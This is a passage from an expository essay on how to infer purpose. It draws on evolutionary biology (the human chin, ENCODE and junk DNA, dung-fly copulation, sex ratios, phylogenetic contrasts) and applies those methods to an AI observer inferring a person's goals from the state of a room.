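In an example with two traits, tooth size and jaw length each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. If selection reduces tooth size by one unit and doesn't act on jaw length, the jaw still shrinks by 0.8. From those two changes, the formula correctly recovers a gradient of −1 for teeth and 0 for jaws. If the jaw had shrunk by only 0.5, the gradients would be about −1.7 and +0.8. Selection would have favoured longer jaws, but jaws would have become shorter because selection for smaller teeth outweighed it.

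Von Cramon-Taubadel and colleagues classed a trait as directly selected if its gradient was reliably different from zero and the trait had changed in the gradient's direction. Three of the nine chin traits met this standard: the height of the jaw at its midline, the length of the part that holds the teeth, and the distance from a small opening for a nerve to the bottom of the midline. Three others had changed against their gradients, which they called indirect selection. The gradients of the last three could not be distinguished from zero. The researchers concluded that the chin evolved largely as a by-product, mainly of selection for smaller front teeth and of the skull changes that accompanied upright walking.

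The count of six by-products out of nine is weaker than it sounds, because it includes three traits for which the study found no clear selection. For one of them, the distance from the front teeth to the nerve opening, the 95% confidence interval for the gradient runs from −101 to 195, which includes 173, the estimate for one of the traits classed as directly selected. The method also corrects only for traits the researchers measured. They measured the bone around the teeth but not the teeth, and they acknowledge that selection for smaller teeth would look like selection on the bone. Such selection would strengthen their conclusion, since even the three "direct" traits might then be by-products.

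The nine distances can also be measured in every ape, so they leave out the projecting point that makes a human chin distinctive. The sample has no fossils, so the human branch covers millions of years, although the chin appears only in modern humans.

The University at Buffalo's press release *Keep your chin up* (2026) said that the chin evolved "largely by accident". This blurs the distinction the study was designed to draw, because a by-product of selection is not an accident in the sense that drift is. Von Cramon-Taubadel and Scott Williams, an evolutionary morphologist at New York University, agree in Live Science's *Why are humans the only species with a chin?* that the question is far from settled.

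### How much of the genome is for something?

The null model in the chin study came ready-made from the theory of drift. A longer dispute about human DNA has been largely about which null model to use. In 2012 ENCODE (the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements), a large consortium, reported that it could assign a biochemical function to 80% of the human genome, although only about 2% of the genome encodes proteins. *Genomic and Epigenomic Insights into Nutrition and Brain Disorders* explains that the project drew on 147 cell types, and that most of the genome took part in at least one biochemical event in at least one of them. Such an event might be a protein attaching to the DNA, or transcription, in which the cell copies DNA into RNA.

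A simple null model shows the risk of counting this way. Suppose a useless stretch of DNA has a 1% chance of showing some activity in any one cell type. If cell types were independent, 77% of useless stretches would be active in at least one of 147 cell types. The real chance and the real dependence between cell types could be quite different, so an observer has to estimate both before inferring anything about purpose from a figure like 80%.

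*The Case for Junk DNA* recounts that critics soon objected that ENCODE's definition of function was extremely loose. *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function* compares that definition to saying, after a car hits a pedestrian, that the bonnet's function is to harm pedestrians and the pedestrian's is to dent bonnets.

Other biologists estimate function from evolutionary constraint. Their null model is that mutations build up at a steady rate in DNA that does nothing. Where mutations do harm, selection removes many of them, so the DNA changes more slowly. *Identifying a High Fraction of the Human Genome* compared human DNA with that of 33 other mammals. Across these species, a position free to change would have changed 5.83 times on average, and the chance that it never changed is about e^(−5.83), or 0.3%. If all three billion positions in the genome were free to change, about nine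 million would still be unchanged by chance, so one unchanged position is poor evidence of constraint. Ten neighbouring positions would almost never all stay the same by chance if they mutated independently. The study found constraint in about 7% of the genome, and *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* found slightly more. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* puts the range from such comparisons at 3 to 15%.

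Much of the gap between 80% and 8% comes from using "function" in two senses. ENCODE counted activity, which is at most a sign of a causal role, whereas constraint is evidence of selected effects. In 2020 the consortium's *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* defined functional elements as features that specify a molecular product or an activity with a mechanistic role in regulating genes or the genome. This definition requires more than activity, but it doesn't require a history of selection.

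Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, argue that the constraint estimates are circular because they assume that DNA derived from transposons, sequences that copy themselves around the genome, does nothing. If selection has removed a fifth of the mutations in the DNA used as the standard, that DNA changes a fifth more slowly than the true neutral rate, and any other DNA under equally mild constraint will be wrongly classed as useless. Mattick and Dinger also argue that DNA which regulates genes can change a good deal and still work. Their objections don't justify the 80% figure, since they give no reason to treat every activity as a function, but they do suggest that the 8% estimate is biased towards missing functional DNA.

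### Random DNA as a control

In 2013, the biologist Sean Eddy proposed a more direct null model: putting a very long piece of random DNA into a cell and running ENCODE's tests on it. Any activity it showed could not be the result of selection on its sequence.

Camellato, Brosh and colleagues ran a small version of this experiment in *Synthetic reversed sequences reveal default genomic states* (2024). They took a stretch of about 101,000 DNA letters around a human gene and wrote it backwards, which destroys its instructions but keeps the proportions of the letters and the pattern of repeats. In yeast, both the forward and backward versions had about three times as many places where transcription started, per 100,000 letters, as the yeast's own genome. In mouse stem cells, the backward version produced only 0 to 4 fragments of RNA, compared with the typical 10 to 30 from equally long stretches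 of mouse DNA without genes.

Reversing the DNA nearly quadrupled the number of places where a C is followed by a G, a pair that can attract proteins that silence DNA. Camellato and colleagues therefore built another version with every such pair removed. The silencing marks disappeared, but the DNA stayed inactive. Still, one stretch of this length may be too short to contain a chance cluster of the sequences that start transcription in a mammal.

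Adey, Maddock and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to the whole genome by simulation in *Pervasive Transcription in the Human Genome Exceeds Background Noise*. They ran Puffin-D, an AI model that predicts where transcription will start in a DNA sequence, on the human genome and several scrambled versions of it.

| Version of the genome | Predicted start sites |
|---|---|
| Original | 2,258,412 |
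| Reversed | 522,771 |
| Shuffled in windows of 100 letters, keeping the frequencies of neighbouring pairs | 444,570 |
| Shuffled over 100,000 letters, keeping the frequencies of neighbouring pairs | 17,272 |
| Shuffled in windows of 100 letters, keeping only the frequencies of single letters | 8,498 |
| Shuffled over 100,000 letters, keeping only the frequencies of single letters | 101 |

All the scrambled genomes have far fewer start sites than the original, so Adey and colleagues concluded that background noise does not explain most human transcription. But the amount of noise differs more than 5,000-fold between the gentlest and the harshest scrambling, and the harshest also destroys patterns that mutation creates without selection. Adey and colleagues therefore say that the excess could come from either selection or a bias in mutation that happens to produce start sites. Cai (2026),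 in *"Dark" or "Junk"?*, quotes team member Austen Ganley as saying that it would be very difficult to tell which of the two explains any particular transcript.

The same research group has also tested foreign DNA in living human cells, using a cell line that contains about 35 million letters of DNA from thale cress, a small weed. A Sandwalk blog post, *The activity of "random" DNA supports the junk DNA model* (2025), cites a New Scientist report that the plant's non-coding DNA had about 80% as many transcription start sites per thousand letters as human non-coding DNA. Ganley, Adey and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *The levels of background transcription and splicing in the human genome*. They report that transcription was sparser in the plant DNA than in the human genome, particularly for RNA with the tail that cells add to most finished messenger RNAs, and they infer a mixture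 of noise and function.

If the 80% figure is right, chance could account for up to four in five start sites in human non-coding DNA. The reversed genome suggests a little under one in four for the whole genome. The two figures need not agree, because the comparisons use different DNA and count different regions. As an estimate of noise, the measurement in cells deserves more weight than the prediction. With either figure, transcription alone is weak evidence that a given stretch of DNA has a purpose.

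### Three baselines for a room

An AI system that infers goals can build its null model by simulating the environment three times from the same starting state. The first simulation has nobody in it, the second has a person who acts aimlessly, and the third has a person who pursues only the goals already known.

Suppose Alice has cooked dinner, and the observer knows she wanted to eat. The observer simulates a thousand evenings of each kind and counts how often each feature of the real kitchen appears. The figures are invented.

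| Feature | Nobody there | Aimless person | Person who only wants dinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust on the top shelf | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| Crumbs on the floor | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| Less oil in the bottle | 0% | 5% | 95% |
| All the knives in the block | 100% | 30% | 2% |

The dust would be there even if nobody had come in. Almost anyone spending time in the kitchen might leave crumbs, and cooking accounts for the oil. The knives would also be in the block if nobody had come in, but somebody plainly did, and a cook who cared only about dinner would rarely have put every knife back. The third simulation therefore determines whether to credit the person with a new goal. The first two help explain its result by showing whether a feature comes from the world, from a person's mere presence or from a known goal.

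Say the observer starts with a probability of 0.1 that Alice likes her knives put away, and expects to find them there 90% of the time if she does. Then

P(she likes them put away | all in the block) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 0.83

Now suppose the observer gives the same initial probability to her wanting less oil, and expects a lower level 99% of the time if she does. Finding less oil raises the probability that she wants less only from 0.100 to 0.104.

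RLSP already does part of this, which is why it ignored the toy train's position, but it has to infer all of Alice's goals at once. In the earlier example, where the only route to the door was carpeted, the door and the carpet each received a weight of 0.34. If the observer had already known that the door was worth 2 to Alice, the carpet's weight would have been only 0.11. The observer must learn this from something other than the outcome under test, such as an instruction from Alice. Otherwise, the observer could declare carpets a known goal and use them to explain away the door.

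An observer who checks many features will find some that look deliberate only by chance. If each test wrongly rejects the null model 5% of the time, then in a room with 200 features that nobody cares about, about ten will be mistaken for goals. *Genomic indicators of gene function*, a study of which measurements distinguish working DNA from the rest, assigned every sequence a random number and treated it as another measurement, to show what a worthless signal looks like. A designer could similarly add a few random features to a reward function and distrust any real feature that gets no more weight than the random ones.

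A person may still want a feature that the baselines explain. An oven warms the kitchen whether or not the cook is cold, so the third simulation will predict the warmth perfectly. But Alice may have chosen to bake rather than make a salad partly because it was January and she wanted a warmer kitchen. The warm kitchen is therefore no evidence either way, and the observer should keep its earlier probability that she wanted the warmth.

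### When the simulation is wrong

All three baselines depend on the dynamics, and an error there can make an observer infer a goal that doesn't exist or miss one that does. A false goal can appear when the model leaves out a process, as with the settling dust, or exaggerates one. Suppose a simulator gives every picture on a wall a 0.1% chance of falling each hour, when real pictures hardly ever fall. After six weeks with nobody there, any one picture would have only a 36% chance of still hanging in the simulation. Because the small hourly error accumulates over six weeks and ten pictures, the chance that all ten would still be up is about 1 in 24,000, so the observer would wrongly infer that somebody keeps rehanging them.

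The simulated aimless person also introduces error. If it chooses every movement at random, it will bump into furniture in ways no real person does, since even people who don't care about vases dislike walking into them. Every unbroken object then looks protected by comparison. The harshest shuffling in the genome study had the same problem, because it removed so much that almost any activity looked like an achievement. A better baseline keeps the ordinary habits people have when moving through a room and removes only the preference being tested.

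Dynamics learned from data can hide goals instead. If a system learned how kitchens change by watching inhabited ones, it may have learned that dirty plates become clean overnight. Its simulation of an empty kitchen will then include the washing-up, so it can't infer anything from clean plates about the people who washed them. Puffin-D raises a similar concern. Its designers trained it on natural human DNA, but Adey and colleagues needed predictions for DNA unlike any in nature. They checked it against the two backward sequences from the mouse experiment, and it correctly predicted almost no activity. However, a model that wrongly predicted no activity for all unfamiliar DNA would also have passed that check. Adey and colleagues call for more experiments with random DNA in human cells.

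For a house, the corresponding experiment is easy. The owner goes away for a week, and the designers compare the empty rooms with the simulator's prediction. The comparison should include things that change by themselves, such as dust and houseplants, because even a simulator in which nothing changes would predict the furniture perfectly.

Where the dynamics are uncertain, the observer can run the baselines under several plausible versions of them, as the chin study did with its population sizes. If the simulated pictures fall often in one version but never in another, the observer should not yet conclude that anybody is rehanging them.

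## Testing whether the supposed target predicts the details

A null model can show that chance and ordinary processes fail to explain a feature, but many targets might still explain it. To test one of them, an observer can work out what a process with that target would have produced and compare its details with those of the actual feature. Biologists do this with optimality models, such as the earlier model of a parent bird collecting insects.

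Besides a target and constraints, such a model needs a list of options. For the bird, these were the numbers of insects it could bring per trip. A bad list can spoil the prediction. Potochnik (2008), in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, imagines that kangaroos would do better if they ran on two legs. The first small changes towards running would make a kangaroo worse at moving around, so running would hardly ever evolve, and we learn little about real kangaroos from a model that includes it.

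### Parker's dung flies

Female yellow dung flies lay their eggs on fresh cattle dung, where males wait to copulate with them and then guard them while they lay. Most females arrive already carrying sperm, which a new mate gradually displaces with his own. The longer he copulates, the more of her eggs he fertilizes, but each extra minute adds less than the one before and delays his search for another female.

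The biologist Geoff Parker began measuring these gains in the 1960s. In *How Soon Hath Time… A History of Two “Seminal” Publications*, he recalls irradiating males so that the eggs they fertilized would not hatch, which let him tell one male's eggs from another's. On average, the last male to mate fertilized over 80% of the eggs the female had yet to lay.

The supposed target is the number of eggs fertilized per minute:

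rate = G(t) / (S + t)

Here t is the time spent copulating, G(t) is the number of eggs gained, and S is the time it takes to find and guard each female. By the marginal value theorem, the male should leave when one more minute would add fewer eggs than his average minute does. Simmons, Parker and Hosken (2020) report in *Evolutionary insight from a humble fly* that this model predicted copulation would last 42 minutes, and the flies took about 36.

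To illustrate how much those six minutes matter, suppose S is 160 minutes and G(t) is proportional to 1 − e^(−t/16), which puts the optimum at about 42 minutes. A male who stopped at 36 would fertilize only 0.6% fewer eggs per minute, so selection against stopping early would be weak. If the true value of S were 100 minutes, the optimum would be 36 and there would be no gap.

The gap could therefore come from an error in measuring S, from a disadvantage that the model omits, or from selection too weak to close it. It could also reflect the female's interests. She can start laying within 16 minutes of arriving, and females who have finished laying shake violently during unwanted copulations, which shortens them by about 15 minutes. We can't tell from the two averages alone which explanation is right, whether the flies are perfectly efficient, or whether selection favoured efficiency. The averages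 do count against some rival targets, such as fertilizing as many of each female's eggs as possible, however long it takes. If selection had favoured that, males should stay much longer. On the invented curve, a male would need 74 minutes to get 99% of the eggs he could ever get from one female.

A more detailed prediction is less likely to be right by luck. Small males transfer sperm more slowly and take longer to find and guard another female, so Parker's model predicts that they copulate for longer, and they do. *On the copulation duration of the yellow dung fly (scathophaga stercoraria)* presents a rival model that tracks a male's sperm reserves and assumes that he optimizes over a whole day. This model predicts that larger males copulate for longer. An average of 36 minutes might fit either model, but the effect of size favours Parker's.

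Some comparisons are weaker tests than they look. Copulations last 10% longer in experiments without dung. According to Simmons and colleagues, the theory predicts shorter copulations away from dung if every male meets virgin females equally often in both places, but probably longer ones if searching elsewhere is an alternative tactic. Until we know which is true of the flies, either result is compatible with the theory.

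### How the outcome should change with conditions

A target can also predict how an outcome should change when conditions do. Fisher's theory of the sex ratio, which Sober used against Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini, assumes that males compete for mates across the whole population. In 1967 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton considered insects that mate where they hatch, before the females leave. If only one mother has laid eggs there, her sons compete only with each other, and she needs just enough of them to mate with her daughters. If n mothers lay equal numbers of eggs in the same place, the best proportion of sons for each is

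(n − 1) / 2n

For two mothers, the predicted share of sons is a quarter. Suppose each lays 20 eggs, 5 of them sons and 15 daughters. Each mother's daughters will produce 15 broods, and her sons will father half of all 30 broods, or another 15, for a total of 30. If only one mother switched, her total would fall to about 27 with 10 sons and 10 daughters, or to about 25 with 1 son and 19 daughters.

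The predicted proportion of sons is 37.5% for four mothers and 45% for ten, and it approaches 50% as the number of mothers grows. The formula has no parameters that a biologist could adjust to fit the data. A fixed habit of producing few sons might match the prediction for one number of mothers, but it would not match the predictions for all of them.

Many wasps do produce more sons when more mothers are present, but it is harder to say how closely they follow the formula. Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, collected other biologists' verdicts on a single set of wasp data. One book said the wasps met the predictions with "incredible precision". Another drew readers' attention to the close fit in a graph that left out some of the more deviant data. A third author saw "a great deal of scatter". Orzack and Sober object that such verdicts mean little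 unless somebody has first decided how large a mismatch would count as failure.

The result also depends on the statistical test. The formula predicts that a mother on her own will have no sons. A standard goodness-of-fit test divides by the expected number, so a single son would make the mismatch infinite. A correlation between predicted and observed proportions penalizes such a mismatch far less. Orzack and Sober have no general solution, and ask only that researchers report which test they used so that others can use the same one.

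Studies of fig wasps give a similar result. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptationism and Optimality* describes work by Herre, Machado and West, who found that the theory usually predicts the direction correctly but seldom the numbers. They argue that this result is hard to interpret without also testing the model's assumptions. For Hamilton's formula, this would include checking whether the mothers lay equal numbers of eggs.

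### Orzack and Sober's protocol

Selection can be an important cause of a trait without fully explaining it. Suppose the best form of a trait requires two different versions of a gene, one from each parent. When two parents with that form breed, on average only half their offspring will have it, so that form can't spread to everyone, however strongly selection favours it.

Orzack and Sober's protocol is meant to detect this difference. The researcher builds a "censored" model, in which selection is the only evolutionary influence, and compares it with models that add others, such as genetic drift or the way the trait is inherited. If the censored model's quantitative predictions fit the data and the additions would not significantly improve them, selection may be a sufficient explanation. But the researcher must also check that the model fits every individual equally well.

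The second requirement is needed because populations with the same average can differ in how individuals behave. A female digger wasp can dig her own nest or enter one that another female has dug. If the best mix is 60% digging, a population could reach it with every female digging 60% of the time, or with 60% of females always digging and the others never digging. In the second population, something other than selection has to explain why one female digs and another doesn't.

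In New Hampshire, Jane Brockmann and Richard Dawkins found that the wasps matched the predicted mix and that individual females did not differ significantly. The same model failed for a population in Michigan. Another study compared 12 strains of a parasitic wasp and found that most changed their sex ratios in the predicted direction, but none came close enough to the predicted numbers, and some fitted better than others. Orzack and Sober concluded that selection was important there but had not produced the optimum. They had looked at hundreds of studies and found only these two sets that included both checks.

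Even the New Hampshire result calls for some caution, because a female typically makes only about a dozen of these decisions in her life. A female who digs 60% of the time and one who digs 80% could easily have similar records. Orzack and Sober themselves warn that studying too few individuals makes a population look uniform, which favours the optimality model.

The same check applies in a house. Suppose Alice and Bob took turns setting the thermostat, to 18 degrees one evening and 22 the next, instead of settling on 20. The average temperature would be exactly what we'd expect from an occupant who wanted 20 degrees, but every evening would be two degrees off.

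### Objections to the protocol

In *Testing Adaptationism*, a reply first published in 1996, Brandon and Rausher (2017) call both the hypothesis and the test "seriously flawed". They argue that the protocol is biased because researchers using it credit selection whenever a model with selection alone fits, even if a model with drift alone would have fit equally well. Godfrey-Smith agrees that the main statement of the protocol has this gap, though he notes that Orzack and Sober do ask for more evidence when several explanations fit. In principle, researchers can easily fix this by giving the rival models the same chance to succeed.

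Brandon and Rausher also object to using optimality models to test how important selection is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they compare this to theft, because such models conflict with facts that hold for all organisms. Potochnik answers that biologists seldom claim that selection is the only important influence. They usually claim only that the model correctly describes selection's contribution, which is compatible with a moderate gap between prediction and observation. This defence is fair, but the weaker claim is easier to satisfy, so a rough fit does not show that the trait is optimal.

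Another difficulty is deciding how far back a model should go. Zhang (2022), in *Empirical adaptationism revisited*, imagines a population with three variants of a trait. The best one is rare and disappears by chance, and selection then spreads the second best. Selection is sufficient to explain the result in a model that starts after the loss, but not in one that starts earlier. Similarly, if Alice uses her second-favourite mug every day because she has broken her favourite, an observer whose model starts after the accident will mistake it for her favourite.

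Brandon and Rausher suggest starting from the time when all the relevant variants existed. Zhang accepts this for a single trait, but thinks it creates a problem for Orzack and Sober's larger plan to test adaptationism as a whole by counting the results of 40 or 50 such studies. One study might cover less than two decades of evolution in laboratory bacteria and another 200 million years in a deep-sea fish, and it isn't clear why they should count equally. Orzack and Sober had hoped biologists might complete the plan within about ten years, but Zhang points out that nobody had done so after 28 years.

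Godfrey-Smith raises the problem of overfitting. A model with more adjustable parts will usually fit the data better, even if the extra parts capture only accidents. Comparing a simple selection model with a more detailed one on the same data therefore unfairly favors the detailed one. He proposes comparing models of similar complexity, for example a detailed account of selection with an equally detailed account of some other influence.

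Another answer is to test both models on data that wasn't used to fit either one. Suppose an observer records where Alice keeps ten mugs on five evenings. A short rule, that she wants the mugs she uses most within reach, correctly predicts where eight of them are. A longer rule, with exceptions for particular mugs, correctly predicts all ten. On the next five evenings, the short rule is still right about eight mugs, but the longer rule is right about only six. This pattern is typical of overfitting. The longer rule does worse because its exceptions described where the mugs happened to be, and Alice had no reason to put them there again.

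### Adding constraints until the model fits

When a prediction fails, the biologist can reject the proposed target or look for a missing constraint. *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience* (2020) points out that a system's failure to reach the predicted optimum can reveal unexpected goals or constraints. But a modeller can make almost any system look optimal by assuming a hidden penalty.

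The dung flies are a good example of a legitimate revision. An early model assumed that a male's sperm directly pushed his rivals' sperm out of the female's storage organs. It predicted copulation times well, except that very small males stopped much sooner than expected. Studies of the females' tissues and of isotope-labelled sperm then showed that the sperm first enter a separate chamber, and that movements of the female's ducts carry them into storage. Simulations of this process with measured values predicted times close to those observed for males of every natural size.

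They could have closed the gap more easily by assuming that very small males tire early. Without separate evidence of tiredness, that assumption would only have restated the gap. The evidence for indirect transfer came from where the sperm went and did not depend on copulation times. Orzack and Sober similarly require that a new constraint have independent support and that the revised model then fit different individuals equally well.

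Biologists disagree about whether a constraint is a rival explanation to selection or one of the conditions under which selection works. The answer can depend on which alternatives one has in mind, as with the steel vases that the shop didn't sell.

### Measuring how optimized something is

Few systems reach an exact optimum, so some researchers now estimate how close a system comes to one. Much of this work concerns metabolism. *Generalized Inverse Optimal Control and its Application in Biology* (2024) describes flux balance analysis, which assumes that a cell uses up each intermediate chemical as fast as it makes it. The method calculates which reaction rates would best serve a chosen objective, such as growth. Its predictions have often agreed well with experiments.

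*Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) nevertheless calls exact maximization of growth an "extreme hypothesis", because a cell would need infinite information to set every rate perfectly. The alternative is to give every feasible set of rates v a probability that increases with growth:

P(v) ∝ exp(β · growth(v))

This has the same form as the model of a noisily rational person, with β now measuring how closely the cell's rates concentrate near the optimum. To reach the growth rate the review considers, the cell needs about 40 bits of information, enough to pick one possibility out of a trillion. The model also predicts how the spread of growth rates among cells depends on their average. Measurements of cells growing in low doses of antibiotics confirmed this prediction, which is better evidence for the model than a match to the average alone.

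Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems*, developed a similar method for the nervous system and demonstrated it on data from the visual cortex. They turn a theory of what neurons are for into a prior, which gives higher probability to settings that serve the supposed purpose better. When data are scarce, the theory largely determines the estimate, but as data accumulate they can outweigh it. According to a talk abstract on the seminar website World Wide, complex systems may have many equally good settings, so distance from any one of them is a poor measure of fit. The method helps with this problem.

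An observer could score a kitchen the same way, by how much better it serves a candidate goal than most feasible kitchens do. The observer would have to score the kitchen on rival goals too, since a kitchen arranged for quick cooking may also be easy to clean.

Whether every individual fits the prediction remains a separate question, as data on single cells show. *Single-cell metabolic flux analysis reveals coexisting optimal sub-groups, cross-feeding, and mixotrophy* (2025) compared the carbon and nitrogen uptake of single photosynthetic bacteria with the limits set by a metabolic model. In standard conditions, all but six cells were within those limits. Some were along the edges, where growth per unit of carbon or nitrogen is close to its maximum. This suggests that cells in different states coexist in one culture. By Orzack and Sober's standard, such a mixture would count against a model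 that predicts one best state for every cell. Godfrey-Smith is more lenient, because selection can itself maintain a stable mixture of types.

### Predicting what Alice leaves behind

The same method works for human goals. Before looking at the result, the observer should write down the candidate goal, Alice's options, the constraints, how often she makes mistakes and what result would count as failure.

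Suppose the observer thinks that Alice wants only apples. She has been in the garden for 100 steps and can pick an apple every 5, so she should have 20. If the basket holds only 2, that is strong evidence against this explanation. Even if each attempt had a 50% chance of failing, she would have about 10 on average, and the chance of 2 or fewer would be about 1 in 5,000.

RLSP reacts to such a shortfall by lowering the weight on apples. That may be right, but an algorithm that only looks for the best weights will return an answer even when no weights explain the basket well. The observer should therefore simulate Alice with the inferred weights and compare the results with the rest of the garden. An Alice who barely cared about apples would have spent most of the 100 steps wandering, and would probably have left footprints everywhere. If the only footprints lead from the tree to the basket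 and back to the house, a weak preference is a poor explanation too.

The observer can also check the consequences of other explanations for the shortfall. If only two apples were ripe, there should be no ripe ones left on the tree. If Alice ate the rest, there should be cores. If she arrived just ten steps ago, a camera at the gate might show it. An explanation that has no consequence except the missing apples deserves little credit, like the explanation that the small flies were tired.

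Perhaps she wanted two apples. This explanation exactly matches what is in the basket, but the observer thought of it only after counting the apples, so it needs a test on another day. A day just like the first would be a weak test, because many explanations that fit the first basket would predict the same result again. A better test would be a day when she has 200 steps. If she wants two apples, the basket should still hold two, but if she collects them slowly for as long as she is in the garden, it should hold about four.

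## Testing the purpose across independent cases

Biologists can test an idea about a feature's purpose by comparing species, an approach they call the comparative method. If the feature serves that purpose, it should appear repeatedly where the purpose matters and less often where it doesn't. Dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs both descend from land animals, and each evolved a streamlined body after its ancestors took to the sea. This is good evidence that the shape is for moving through water. Comparison can also count against a proposed purpose, as it did with the sutures of the mammalian skull.

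The strength of this evidence depends on the number of times the feature arose, which can be much smaller than the number of species that have it. About 90 living species of whales, dolphins and porpoises are streamlined, but they inherited the shape from a common ancestor, so they count as roughly one case. *Detecting adaptive evolution in phylogenetic comparative analysis using the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model* (Cressler, Butler and King, 2015) accordingly describes the modern method as inferring evolutionary processes from both species' traits and their family tree, or phylogeny.

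Anthropologists met the same difficulty in 1888, when Edward Tylor presented correlations between marriage customs in about 350 societies. Francis Galton asked how many of those societies had copied their customs from one another or inherited them from the same source.

### Forty flats and two landlords

Suppose an observer guesses that people use doormats to protect pale carpets, and visits forty flats to check. Twenty have a pale carpet and a doormat, and the other twenty have a dark carpet and no doormat. Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance would produce an association at least this strong. There are 137,846,528,820 ways to choose which twenty flats get a doormat. Only two of them give a perfect association, one with doormats in all the pale-carpeted flats and one with doormats in all the others. So

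p = 2 / 137,846,528,820 ≈ 0.000000000015

or about 1.5 in 100 billion.

The observer then learns that one landlord furnished all the flats with pale carpets and another furnished the rest. Each landlord made one decision and repeated it twenty times. With only two decisions, the doormats can be assigned to either landlord, and both assignments give a perfect association, so p = 1. The flats no longer provide any evidence that doormats go with pale carpets.

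Finding more landlords would help, but visiting more flats with the same landlords would not. If half the landlords chose pale carpets and the association stayed perfect, p would be 0.33 with four landlords, 0.10 with six and 0.03 with eight, even if each owned just one flat. A single landlord could also provide several cases if he had furnished his flats years apart and put doormats only in those with pale carpets. But eight landlords might count as only one case if they all bought from a shop that sold doormats and pale carpets as a set.

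### Independent contrasts

Species are rarely as simple as two sets of identical flats, because each shares more history with some species than with others. The American biologist Joseph Felsenstein published the standard correction in 1985. Two sister species started out the same, so any difference between them has arisen since they split. If traits change at random, that difference is independent of the difference between any other pair of sisters. Felsenstein's method therefore works with differences, called contrasts, instead of with the species themselves:

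contrast = (x₁ − x₂) / √(v₁ + v₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two species' values for a trait, and v₁ and v₂ are the lengths of their branches since the split. Dividing by the square root puts all the contrasts on the same scale, because lineages that split longer ago tend to differ more. The method then replaces each pair with an estimate of their ancestor's value and compares the ancestors in the same way, lengthening their branches because the estimates are uncertain. A tree of n species yields n − 1 contrasts.

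*Controls for Phylogeny and Robust Analysis in Pareto Task Inference* (Adler, Tendler and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with four invented species and two traits. Species 1 has the values (2, 3), species 2 has (3, 1), species 3 has (9, 4) and species 4 has (5, 6). Species 1 and 2 are sister species, and so are 3 and 4.

| Comparison | Difference in first trait | Difference in second trait | Divided by | Contrasts |
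|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species 1 to species 2 | +1 | −2 | 2 | 0.50 and −1.00 |
| Species 3 to species 4 | −4 | +2 | 3 | −1.33 and 0.67 |
| Ancestor of 1 and 2 to ancestor of 3 and 4 | +4.5 | +3 | 2.96 | 1.52 and 1.01 |

The correlation between the traits is 0.44 if we treat the species as four independent cases, but only 0.05 if we use the contrasts. The two traits differ in opposite directions within each pair of sister species, so the apparent association came entirely from the one old difference between the pairs.

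### When one event looks like many

Contrasts can still overstate the evidence. Suppose the observer applies the method to the forty flats and treats each landlord's flats as a family, which gives 39 contrasts. Flats with the same landlord do not differ, so 38 of the contrasts are zero for both features, and the last compares the two landlords. The zeros do not affect the correlation, so it is 1. A program that counted all 39 contrasts would report overwhelming evidence, even though only one of them shows a difference.

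Felsenstein designed contrasts for measurements, and biologists use other tests for features that are simply present or absent. Wayne Maddison and Richard FitzJohn warned in 2015 that those tests can also produce a strong correlation from a single historical event. For example, all living mammals have hair and three small bones in the middle ear, and no other living vertebrates have either. Thousands of species fit the pattern, but both traits arose on the one long branch that led to mammals, perhaps millions of years apart.

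Two unrelated traits can pass a statistical test for a link because they changed together once. If an evolutionary tree has 100 equally long branches and each trait arises once, they have a 1 in 100 chance of arising on the same branch, so finding them together looks like fairly good evidence of a link. But mammals acquired many traits on their branch. Even ten would form 45 pairs, and every pair would pass the same test. The observer should therefore count how many times two features changed together, and distrust even a tiny p-value if they did so only once.

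### Defaults, templates and copied code

Suppose a company has 200 online services that all began as copies of one template with a 30-second request timeout. An observer who counted each service as an independent case would conclude that the company's engineers strongly prefer 30 seconds, even though one engineer may have chosen the number once.

Now suppose ten teams have since changed the limit, all in services that depend on slow outside systems, and nine of them raised it. If teams were equally likely to raise or lower it, nine or more out of ten would raise it only about 1% of the time. Those ten changes are better evidence of the limit's purpose than the 190 unchanged copies because, as with contrasts, the evidence is in how each copy differs from its original. The unchanged copies still suggest that the limit doesn't cause serious trouble, since it probably wouldn't have survived in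 190 services if it did.

Code often has a better record of descent than biologists have for organisms, because a project's version history shows who first wrote a line and when others copied it. AI coding agents make independent cases harder to count. The agents that Zhu and colleagues tested almost always copied the local style, so their copies are no evidence of whether the original was a good choice. When the agents had nothing to copy, nearly all of them chose a lookup table. Sixty projects that use the same lookup table might therefore reflect a habit the models share rather than the judgement of sixty developers.

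Homes are also built from templates. Suppose a robot that learns from where people keep things finds the cutlery to the left of the sink in every flat in a block. It should check whether the builder put the only drawers there.

### Inferring tasks from a triangle

A dispute over Pareto task inference (ParTI) is also mainly about independence. Uri Alon's group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel developed ParTI to discover what tasks organisms or cells have evolved to perform, based on the shape of their trait data, which goes further than testing a proposed purpose.

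Sheftel, Shoval and colleagues (2013) explain the reasoning in *The geometry of the Pareto front in biological phenotype space*. Each task has a best possible form, called its archetype. No animal can match two archetypes at once. For example, no beak is best both for cracking seeds and for picking up insects. Suppose performance at each task gets worse with distance from its archetype, and the archetypes for two tasks lie at (0, 0) and (10, 0) on a graph of two traits. An animal at (4, 3) is 5 units from the first archetype and 6.7 from the second. An animal at (4, 0) is 4 units from the first and 6 from the second, so it is better at both tasks and selection should favour it.

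The same is true of any point off the line between the archetypes. Animals should therefore end up on the line, and their position along it should depend on how much each task matters where they live. This set of best compromises is a Pareto front, on which no animal can improve at one task without getting worse at another. Three tasks give a triangle and four give a tetrahedron, however many traits the biologist measures. If the tasks depend on the traits in different ways, the edges curve, usually mildly, though in extreme cases the front can break into separate pieces.

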